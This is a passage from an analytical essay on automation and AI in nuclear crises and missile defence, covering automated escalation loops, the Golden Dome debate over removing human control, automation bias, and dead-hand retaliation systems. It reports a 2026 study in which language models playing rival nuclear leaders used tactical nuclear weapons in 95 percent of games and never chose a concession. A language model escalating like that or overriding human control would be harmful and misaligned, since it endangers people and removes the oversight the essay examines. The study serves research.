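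The curve of the Earth limits warning time in that case. Software could classify the missile in the first second, but it couldn't identify the warhead inside, and no cabinet could meet in the remaining half-minute. An airborne radar would give more time than a better algorithm because it could detect the missile from further away.

Much else about the conflict is disputed. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting took place. The two governments disagree about how many aircraft India lost. Donald Trump took credit for the ceasefire, while India said the two militaries had arranged it directly. None of these accounts shows that AI determined how fast the conflict moved.

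Pakistan did not answer the strike with nuclear weapons, whatever its leaders thought during those seconds. It had also held back in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. In both cases Pakistan could wait for the missile to land and see what it was. Waiting would be much harder if its leaders believed the first few missiles could destroy their ability to retaliate.

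### When automated systems react to each other

Two automated defences can escalate a conflict if each treats the other's response as a new attack. If each side answers every action with one that is 20 percent stronger, the twentieth response is about 38 times as strong as the first action. If people respond once a day, this takes nearly three weeks, and somebody will probably notice in time to step in. If software responds once a second, it takes 20 seconds, which is probably too short for anyone to intervene. Whether the conflict grows depends on the response rules, since the exchange would die out at either speed if each response were 20 percent weaker than the last.

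Financial markets have had real cases of automated systems reacting to one another at machine speed. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. Market regulators traced much of the fall to a program that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs began passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied.

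Something similar could happen in a cyber conflict, where a defence that disconnects a network or counter-attacks may set off the other side's defences. Satellites that dodge each other could also set off each other's responses, though more slowly. But traders in a market share an exchange, which can pause everyone at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards. Two militaries have no shared authority that can do this, and the destruction of a satellite can't be reversed. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners can learn from small failures, whereas two countries' defence systems might interact at full strength for the first time during a crisis.

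Other differences make a military spiral less likely. Ships, aircraft and missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets, and their numbers are limited. A government can also require a person to approve any action outside its own networks, although later approvals may be hurried. The analogy is therefore closest for cyber operations and jamming, and weakest for nuclear weapons, which no state is known to have connected to such a response loop.

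RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game about a future crisis in East Asia in which the United States, its allies and China had many autonomous systems. Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave these systems. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single exploratory game with imagined equipment can show one way such escalation could happen, but not how often it would.

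### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London replaced all the human players with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model faced each of the others six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, without seeing the other's choices. The 30 or so actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

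In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After an opponent's nuclear threat or use, models backed down only about a quarter of the time. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. According to the main text, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action in the other two cases, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war, but some footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war.

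Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Nine games were open-ended, with up to 40 turns, and 12 had an explicit time limit. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. On a scale where 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 is all-out war, the median of GPT-5.2's highest moves was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude did better without a deadline, winning all six of its open-ended games and two of six with a time limit.

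If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3 percent chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling in the deadline games. But those games also included a threat to the regime's survival and fear of a first strike, which might make a player more aggressive however many turns it had, and the calculation can't separate these effects from the deadline's. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully isolate the deadline's effect, though he thinks the consistency of each model's behaviour points to the deadline.

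The deadlines also differ from the time pressure in Blair's budget. The models faced a known last turn, and any model behind on that turn would lose, but they did not have to think faster on each turn. Their position was closer to that of a leader who expects to lose a war by the end of the week than to that of a president with seven minutes to consider an alarm. Such last-chance reasoning still matters for first strikes, because a state that expects to lose its missiles may reason the same way.

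The games can't show what real governments would do, because the states were fictional, the models competed to win, and no people played the same scenarios for comparison. An earlier study that Payne cites did compare language models with national security experts in a US–China crisis, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Newer models may behave differently from these three. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so the results matter more for software that advises officials during a crisis. Researchers could test whether deadlines change that advice by running the same scenario many times with and without a time limit, changing nothing else.

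## How much does human control protect against error?

A person supervising an automated defence can prevent a mistake only if they have time to check the software's output and other information to check it against. When missiles arrive within minutes, they may have neither. The case for human control is still much stronger for nuclear launches than for interceptors, because a mistaken nuclear launch is far worse and a state whose nuclear forces would survive an attack can wait before responding. But people who work with automated aids often approve whatever the software recommends, so human control prevents fewer errors than one might expect.

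### What a person can add

When sensors indicate a launch, a person can use knowledge that the sensors don't provide, as officers did in the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. Software is better at finding a faint track among thousands, and fatigue doesn't affect it. A person is more likely to notice when the evidence as a whole makes no sense, but only if the display shows more than the software's conclusion.

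Software that only recommends an action can still shape the decision. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) proposes that American planners use AI to predict how an enemy would respond to an attack, while humans make the decision. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, imagines asking a model what China would do if the United States bombed a naval base on Hainan island. The imagined answer is a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 percent for no response, 10 percent for a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 percent for one on Hawaii.

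A commander couldn't check those numbers. Nobody has bombed Hainan, so there is no record of how often events the model gives a 10 percent chance happen. The commander could still ask what the model assumed about Chinese leaders, or suggest an option that wasn't on its list.

The person who authorises an interceptor mainly has to make sure that the target isn't a friendly aircraft or a scheduled space launch. A president deciding on nuclear use also has to choose whether to retaliate, against what, and whether to wait, and better data can inform those choices but can't settle them.

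### Firing an interceptor or a nuclear missile

People make two kinds of mistake when they check software. They approve wrong recommendations, and they block right ones or approve them too late. Let e be the share of the software's recommendations to fire that are wrong, c the share of those that a person stops, and v the share of correct recommendations that the person blocks. If W is the harm from a mistaken launch and M the harm from a missed one, the check is worth having when

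e × c × W > (1 − e) × v × M

Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations to launch are wrong, and the person checking them stops 35 percent of the wrong ones and blocks 1 percent of the right ones. On average, the check prevents 3.5 mistaken launches but also blocks about 10 correct ones. It helps only if a mistaken launch does at least about 2.8 times as much harm as blocking a correct one.

If the software recommends firing at a warhead heading for a city, failing to fire could lead to the city's destruction, unless another layer of the defence stops the warhead. A mistaken shot usually just wastes an interceptor. For a state whose submarines can retaliate later, a mistaken nuclear launch is far worse than a delayed one. A fallible person could therefore make a missile defence worse but still be indispensable in a nuclear command post.

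A mistaken interceptor launch can do more harm if it hits an aircraft or another country takes it for an attack. The American long-range interceptors in Alaska use large three-stage rockets, and some would fly towards Russia to intercept North Korean missiles. An interceptor might at first look like a nuclear missile to a Russian warning satellite. Radar could later show that its path didn't fit an attack, but the first few minutes would be dangerous in a crisis.

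Interceptors in orbit would have to fire at a missile in its boost phase, before anyone could be sure where it was going. China makes about 90 space launches a year. If software mistook one in 1,000 of them for an attack and nobody checked, the interceptors would fire at one about every 11 years. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a software error as an explanation, especially if astronauts had been on board.

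### From in the loop to on the loop

General Guetlein, the director of Golden Dome, wants operators to choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated". He expects them to choose more automation as a fight speeds up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). In September 2026 he said command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime.

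Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, ask who would decide that the threat had grown enough to increase the automation. They work in the industry and support the programme, but worry that an adversary could learn what makes operators increase it. The plan also removes the person from the decision in a crisis, when a rival is most likely to misread a mistaken shot.

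Other officials also want faster systems with fewer people. Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programmes, told Defense News that AI would reduce the number of soldiers needed to control fire. He wanted "trigger points" at which the software would return a decision to a human if it lacked the authority to make it. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Major General Mark Piper, NORAD's deputy director of operations, wants an automated network that can respond in milliseconds. After a test against drones and cruise missiles in June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the system had "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" the threats, according to Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026). His description does not rule out an operator standing ready to stop the system.

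Some of the strongest claims for reducing human control come from Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that hopes to build parts of the Golden Dome missile defence system. Dan Wald, its director of AI, described moving the human "from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" for fire control. In Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), he estimates that this could cut a crew from a dozen people to two. Patrick Biltgen, the firm's vice president for space AI, said that "the human is the weak point in the loop" and that some situations might need "full auto mode", according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). Booz Allen has a contract to develop space-based interceptors, and Payload reports that the company has also proposed satellites that would select among themselves which one should ram a missile. This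 commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, though it doesn't make Wald and Biltgen wrong.

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, goes further. At an event run by a group that campaigns for missile defence, she said the timelines left no room for a person in or on the loop and required "fully autonomous command and control". Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025) records her main calculation, that an interceptor chasing a hypersonic missile has less than about seven seconds between receiving its last update on the target's position and finding the target with its own sensor.

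That calculation shows only that a person can't steer the interceptor at the end of its flight, which nobody proposes. It leaves open whether a person can authorise the launch beforehand. Her point about large attacks is stronger. At five seconds per interceptor, one person would need 50 minutes to approve 600 of them individually, and Wald's crew of two would need 25. Ten people could do it in five minutes, or one person could approve a firing plan for the whole attack.

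Whether there are a few seconds for human approval may also depend on how much a government is willing to spend. If approval added 20 seconds to the earlier boost-phase example, each interceptor's reach would fall from 600 to 500 kilometres, and the constellation would need about 11,200 satellites instead of 7,800. At the Congressional Budget Office's prices, the extra satellites would cost roughly $75 billion, not counting replacements. A government might reasonably refuse to pay that, but its reason for automating would then be to save money.

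ATARC's *Space Innovation & Defense* (2025), a white paper on Golden Dome, describes AI as a decision-support tool that is not yet mature enough for autonomous lethal decisions. CSIS's *The Golden Dome as a Service* suggests that the Pentagon could rent space-based interceptors from companies, with a government employee still deciding whether to fire.

### Experiments with automated aids

The best-known evidence of automation bias comes from an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 1999. They asked 80 students to monitor gauges, which were always accurate, in a simple flight simulation, and gave half of them an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students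 followed the aid about 65 percent of the time. If military crews did the same, they would stop only about a third of the software's wrong recommendations.

Professionals can make the same mistake. Mosier and her colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false engine-fire warning. Every pilot who saw it shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, on a task closer to air defence. Participants first judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this levelled off among people who knew more.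 The participants were members of the public whose choices had no real consequences, so the experiment is better evidence of how knowledge affects trust than of how often an officer would make the mistake.

Later work suggests that automation bias is common but not inevitable. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. The third experiment tested civil servants soon after a scandal in which an algorithm had helped authorities wrongly accuse parents of fraud. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed the person alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI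 was better. Requiring human approval may therefore worsen decisions when software outperforms its operators, although few of the experiments imitated a rare error with terrible consequences.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they couldn't get the wider picture of the airspace from headquarters because part of their communications equipment had not arrived.

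The next day an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar, apparently believing that an enemy radar had locked on to him. Nobody was hurt. After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April the software showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case it was real. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired, killing Nathan White, the pilot of an American F/A-18.

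Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so about 18 percent of their targets were friendly. An American investigation found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software of a largely automatic system. Horowitz treats the cases as examples of automation bias. That fits the Tornado case, in which the crew accepted a wrong label. White's death also involved an order that didn't have the effect the officer intended, and better judgement about the target might not have prevented that.

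Both cases show that nominal human control may offer little protection against error. The crew in the Tornado case were in the loop, but they had no good independent evidence and only a minute to act. In the second case, the standby setting looked like a safeguard, but one routine order removed it. Golden Dome's adjustable automation could fail in the same way if an operator misunderstood which setting was in force.

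### When people make the mistake

People can also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending to attack. In 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people, hours after Iran fired missiles at American bases. The crew had moved their radar without realigning it, and according to the Iranian investigation the operator fired without permission after failing to reach his superiors. Software using the same misaligned radar might have failed too, but a simple program could have blocked firing until the crew realigned the radar.

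People also err by not firing. In January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that the base launched no interceptor. The attack killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40.

Automation can save lives by taking over from people at the right moment. A system on American F-16s that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. Its task is unusually easy to define, because no pilot wants to hit the ground, and engineers could test it many times. Checking a radar's alignment or keeping an interceptor out of a known airliner's path has some of the same advantages, but deciding whether a few unidentified missiles mean nuclear war has none of them.

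### From too much trust to too little

Horowitz tries to explain why armed forces may trust a system too much at one time and too little at another. In his three-stage account, early enthusiasm makes people overestimate a technology, which leads to automation bias. Accidents and disappointment then produce a "trust gap", in which people avoid the technology even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance, which he calls calibration.

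He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability, because a military might rely on poor warning software or overestimate its ability to find enemy weapons. In the second stage, officers might ignore software that could have identified a false alarm. He illustrates this trust gap with Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders that already worked well. He also cites survey research, now almost ten years old, in which soldiers preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones with identical capabilities.

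The evidence only partly fits this sequence. In his experiment with Kahn, the least knowledgeable people were slightly distrustful and those with a little knowledge were overconfident, which is almost the reverse of his first two stages. The experiment compared different people at one time, while the sequence describes how a whole community changes, so both could be right. The Patriot is harder to reconcile with the sequence, because its crews still trusted it too much in 2003, when it had been in service for nearly 20 years. Long experience of a system that usually works may make people stop checking it.

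Frequent software updates could also keep officers from calibrating their trust, since they might learn the faults of one version just as another replaces it. Nuclear warning may never provide enough real cases to show how much trust is right. Horowitz calls the model notional and accepts that some technologies and people will not follow it. He suggests that a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, to guard against automation bias.

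Researchers could test Horowitz's account by following crews who use the same software for several years. They would secretly plant wrong recommendations in exercises, then count how many of these the crews accepted and how many correct ones they rejected. If he is right, crews should first accept too many wrong recommendations, later reject too many correct ones, and finally make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The results would count against his account if crews accepted more wrong recommendations each year, or if both kinds of mistake stayed common. Without separate measures of trust and performance, almost any accident could be made to fit one of his stages afterwards.

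### What real control requires

An operator needs enough time to form a judgement before it is too late for a refusal to have any effect. Lozano's trigger points could make this harder, because software that handles the easy cases will return the difficult ones to the operator, possibly with only seconds left. Pilots face a similar problem. Horowitz uses the Air France crash of 2009 as an example of trusting an autopilot too much, but the autopilot had disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and failed to respond to a correct stall warning. A defence crew that has spent hours only supervising may be just as unprepared to take over.

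The operator also needs information that hasn't passed through the same software. A second screen showing the same classification doesn't provide an independent check. The crew in the Tornado incident needed contact with headquarters, and warning officers in 1979 and 1980 needed data straight from the sensors. A rule that covers only the final decision to fire may not ensure that operators get such information, because software may already have chosen which sensors to use and which data to send first. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, does not cover those choices. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon.

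Training has to expose operators to failures of the software. Elin Bahner and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its advice more carefully, though the training did not remove the problem completely. Much of this work is still to come for Golden Dome. The general in charge of the Army's missile defence command said in October 2026 that its air-defence soldiers could run the system "with some training", according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). The task force preparing for Golden Dome was still working out how the system would operate.

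A crew that approves every recommendation may have excellent software or may have stopped checking. Commanders can plant errors to help find out which. If a crew catches all of 30 planted errors, commanders can be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than about one in ten similar ones. The miss rate on routine duty may be higher, since people check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise.

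Finally, the operator has to be free to refuse. An officer who blocks a correct recommendation may allow a city to be destroyed and lose their career, while one who approves a wrong recommendation can blame the software, which gives officers a reason to approve. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer for their response time. An air force that judged its crews mainly by speed would therefore do little to make them check the software.

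The Space Review recommends naming the person with authority to override an automated decision, and recording what the system observed, which options it rejected and which model version it used. The record can't stop a mistaken launch, but it lets investigators see whether the operator had a real chance to prevent it.

When there is no time for a person to approve each action, people can still write and rehearse the rules beforehand. Gopalaswamy and Dant give the example of Israel's civil defence command, which can issue a public warning within seconds of a radar detection, without human approval. Israel has tested those rules against thousands of real launches, and a mistaken warning mostly sends people to shelters unnecessarily. Golden Dome's operators would have far less experience of real attacks when they decided how much to automate, and some of their mistakes could destroy another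 country's spacecraft.

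## Would automated retaliation deter a first strike?

Automated retaliation could deter a first strike that aims to kill a country's leaders, as long as the attacker knows about it and enough of the country's weapons survive. It also creates a new way for a nuclear war to start by mistake, and a government could use it to threaten others as well as to protect itself.

Suppose an attacker thinks it has a 50 percent chance of killing a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. If nobody else can give the order, the attacker has the same chance of escaping retaliation. An automatic system that works nine times in ten would cut that chance to 5 percent, so killing the leaders would gain the attacker very little. But even a guaranteed order achieves nothing if the first strike also destroys most of the country's missiles and the attacker's missile defences can stop the rest.

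### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union started developing Perimeter under a government decree of August 1974, according to Missilery.info. Engineers put a powerful radio transmitter on a command missile so that it could broadcast launch orders in flight if an attack had cut the ordinary links. In *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, Smith describes a missile launch from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia on 13 November 1984, followed about 40 minutes later by the launch of an intercontinental missile from a silo in Kazakhstan. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* identifies the first as a command missile and says that Perimeter went on duty in January 1985.

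*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet system worked. Once someone activated it, sensors monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detected one and communication with the leadership had been lost, authority to launch passed to an officer in a protected bunker. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) instead describes three officers in the bunker, whose job was to launch the command rockets.

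In these accounts, people had to activate the system and later launch the rockets. In other accounts, people had a smaller role. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites the journalist David Hoffman's description of a system that became "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders had given the order. It is also unclear whether the officers could have refused to launch. They would have had little to go on except sensor readings and a silent communications line.

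Perimeter may still exist. A former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, Viktor Yesin, has said that Russia modernised it, according to a news agency report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*

### Time to wait, and the cost of secrecy

The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), argued that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union itself. A radar crew might mistake a flock of geese for an American attack, and leaders who thought they had ten minutes to live would feel pressure to launch on warning. If Perimeter could retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether anything exploded. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) similarly calls it an insurance policy to reassure Kremlin hawks, who feared a submarine attack that would give them barely 13 minutes' notice.

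Under the earlier rule for alarms, leaders should be 50 percent sure that an attack is real before launching if waiting and a mistaken launch would do equal harm. If confidence in Perimeter cuts the harm from waiting to a tenth of the harm from a mistaken launch, that threshold rises to about 91 percent.

The Soviet Union could get this benefit without telling anyone, but it couldn't deter the United States with a system the Americans didn't know about. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character complains that a secret doomsday machine is pointless. Thompson found that neither George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, nor the former CIA director James Woolsey had heard of Perimeter. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

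Thompson thought one reason for the secrecy was that the Americans might otherwise have found a way to disable or trick the system. A government can try to avoid this by announcing that a system exists while hiding how it works, but its rival may then suspect a bluff.

Lowther and McGiffin claim that Perimeter did affect American policy. They write that after learning of it, the United States signalled that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. This is hard to reconcile with Woolsey's surprise, since he ran the CIA from 1993 to 1995. But a former CIA director might have reasons to feign surprise.

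Perimeter may also do little to reassure Moscow. In the same report, Yesin said if the United States put missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to plan to strike first. He evidently didn't think Perimeter made it safe to wait for those missiles to land.

### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argue that the United States may need an automated system because its leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive within six minutes of launch. They fear that such weapons could kill the president or cut the command links before anyone ordered a response.

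They considered four remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, such as missiles that move by road and rail. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could place missiles close to its rivals so that they would feel equally exposed and agree to negotiate. The fourth was an AI system that would detect an attack and choose among responses the president had already approved.

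Their *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks about five years later, gave more detail. Soon after taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the response chosen for the most similar one. In automatic mode, it would order that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the rival. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each step, and a person would intervene if they didn't.

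Even without automation, the plan's peacetime rehearsals would prepare presidents better for a real alarm, because presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises. But the automatic mode would lose the feature of Perimeter that allowed Soviet leaders to wait. By most accounts, Perimeter would have acted only after nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership had gone silent. The American system could respond to missiles still in flight, so it would be launch on warning without a person to question the alarm.

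### False launches, lost control and submarines

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien replied that the new Russian weapons change less than Lowther and McGiffin think. Over long distances, Russia's hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, which gives leaders more time. Russia's nuclear torpedo can't reach a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched near Washington are a real danger, but they have been for decades, and an automatic system wouldn't help much if its sensors missed them.

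O'Brien also doubts that software could cope with the data it would receive in a war. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that mastered the board game Go, but in Go both players can see every piece. In a war, the enemy would feed false information to some sensors and destroy others. The system would have to distinguish a real attack from a broken data link without human help.

An automatic system could prevent some attacks, but it could also start a war by launching by mistake. Suppose that the rival has a one in 10,000 chance of trying to kill the leadership during a month-long crisis, and that announcing the system would halve that chance. If a war started by mistake is as bad as one started by the rival, the system lowers the overall risk only if its chance of launching by mistake that month is below one in 20,000. By the statistical rule used earlier for false alarms, testers would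 need about 5,000 years of crisis operation without a mistaken launch to be 95 percent confident that the chance is that low.

A system can also launch exactly as planned when the president no longer wants it to. A response chosen months earlier may be wrong if a rogue officer fired the incoming missile or the rival's leaders are offering a ceasefire. Lowther and McGiffin's plan would give the president more say in planning the response beforehand, but less say over it during a crisis.

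O'Brien suggests less risky ways than automated retaliation to make killing a country's leaders pointless, including mobile command posts and submarines that carry a "letter of last resort". British prime ministers write these letters to tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Commanders can take hours or days to confirm that this has happened.

Suppose that, in the example at the start of this section, submarine crews with such instructions would retaliate nine times in ten. Without automation, they would cut the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 50 percent to 5 percent. Adding an automatic system that also works nine times in ten, and fails independently of the crews, would cut it only to 0.5 percent. A country with secure submarines therefore gains much less from a dead hand than a country without them, but runs the same risk of a mistaken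 launch.

### Automated threats as blackmail

A government could also set such a system to respond to events much less serious than a nuclear attack. Threatening a nuclear-armed opponent with nuclear weapons over a border war usually sounds like a bluff, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A computer doesn't fear death, so handing it the decision may make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car and can no longer swerve.

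One study of this question used a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early warning detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence has confirmed Putin's order.

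| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change (about 39 percent either way) |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
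| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

Each member of the public saw one version, while the members of parliament saw both in random order. In the first survey, 20 percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. The effect on support was less clear in the second survey, possibly because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

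The MPs' answers are the most puzzling, since automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the computer, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, they summarise the study in Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) as showing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but the MPs were only more willing to back down and did not find the threats more credible.

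These results suggest that automation could help an aggressor as well as a defender. Perimeter would have retaliated for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while the imagined Russian system would retaliate for a conventional attack on an invading Russian army. Changing one into the other might take little more than new software, which a rival couldn't see. An automated threat could also backfire. If NATO leaders feared an accidental launch, some would want to back down, but others might want to destroy the system first.

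The survey can't show how leaders would behave in a real crisis. The researchers told respondents that the system was on, but a government would have to judge whether Putin had given up control or kept a hidden override. The respondents also had no advisers, no secret intelligence and nothing at stake, and few of the 117 MPs would ever take part in such a decision. The survey also doesn't show whether a leader would be willing to hand over control. Horowitz himself points out elsewhere that leaders usually want to avoid limiting their own choices about nuclear use.

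### Who would want to automate?

Horowitz argues in his 2026 article that, other things being equal, states less sure of their second-strike capability are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI. He thinks confidence in American forces may be one reason senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into the core of the nuclear system. Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional war, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict, which could explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers.

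Perimeter fits Horowitz's claim if confidence depends on more than the number of warheads. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built the system but feared losing the people who could order their use. The claim is still hard to test, because outsiders can't observe a government's confidence directly, and inferring insecurity from the automated system itself would be circular. Horowitz calls it an empirical question that the coming years should help to answer.

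Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces, though this may only mean that officers have standing orders. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their soldiers may want fewer people between themselves and a launch.

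India's larger conventional forces and the very short missile flight times between the two countries suggest that Pakistan has a motive to automate retaliation. But analysts think Pakistan keeps many warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, and no computer could launch those weapons until crews had assembled them.

Horowitz doesn't say where China falls on this scale, so placing it there is an inference. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China's arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. More warheads, especially on submarines and mobile launchers, should make automation less attractive. But China is also working on launch on warning, which suggests that its leaders still worry about losing their missiles on the ground and may therefore still see value in automation.

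If Horowitz is right, a state that improves its defences may push a rival towards automation. This too is an inference, and no government is known to have automated nuclear launch in response to Golden Dome. In the earlier example of a shield that stops 150 warheads, a system like Perimeter, which waits for explosions, could get only 50 warheads through after a first strike, while one that launched all 1,000 on warning could get 850 through. A strong shield therefore gives the rival a reason to automate launch on warning, the more dangerous option, unless the rival can hide its missiles or move them to sea.

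Russia's nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, is a partial precedent for automated retaliation because it has no crew and Russia developed it in response to missile defences. Horowitz writes that it could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years, though outsiders dispute how close it is to deployment. Even if Russia deploys it, a person may still have to order the attack.

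## Which agreements and design choices could reduce the danger?

Many of the most useful measures need no agreement, because a government can protect its own missiles, separate its networks and keep its sensors independent. Agreements matter more where one side's safety depends on what the other builds or attacks, as with missile shields and warning satellites. By late 2026 governments had agreed on much less. Several had promised that a person would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they had not agreed on what the promise covered or how to check that it was kept.

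### Matching measures to dangers

| Measure | Danger it addresses | Who could adopt it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer interceptors, or none in orbit | A shield stops the retaliation after its owner's first strike | The shield's owner |
| No attacks on warning satellites | A blinded state fears that a nuclear attack has begun | No one, because the owner depends on its rivals' restraint |
| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | A conventional attack damages nuclear command | The networks' owner |
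| Forces that can wait | Leaders feel pressure to launch on warning | The forces' owner |
| Independent sensors | One error looks like two separate detections | The sensors' owner |
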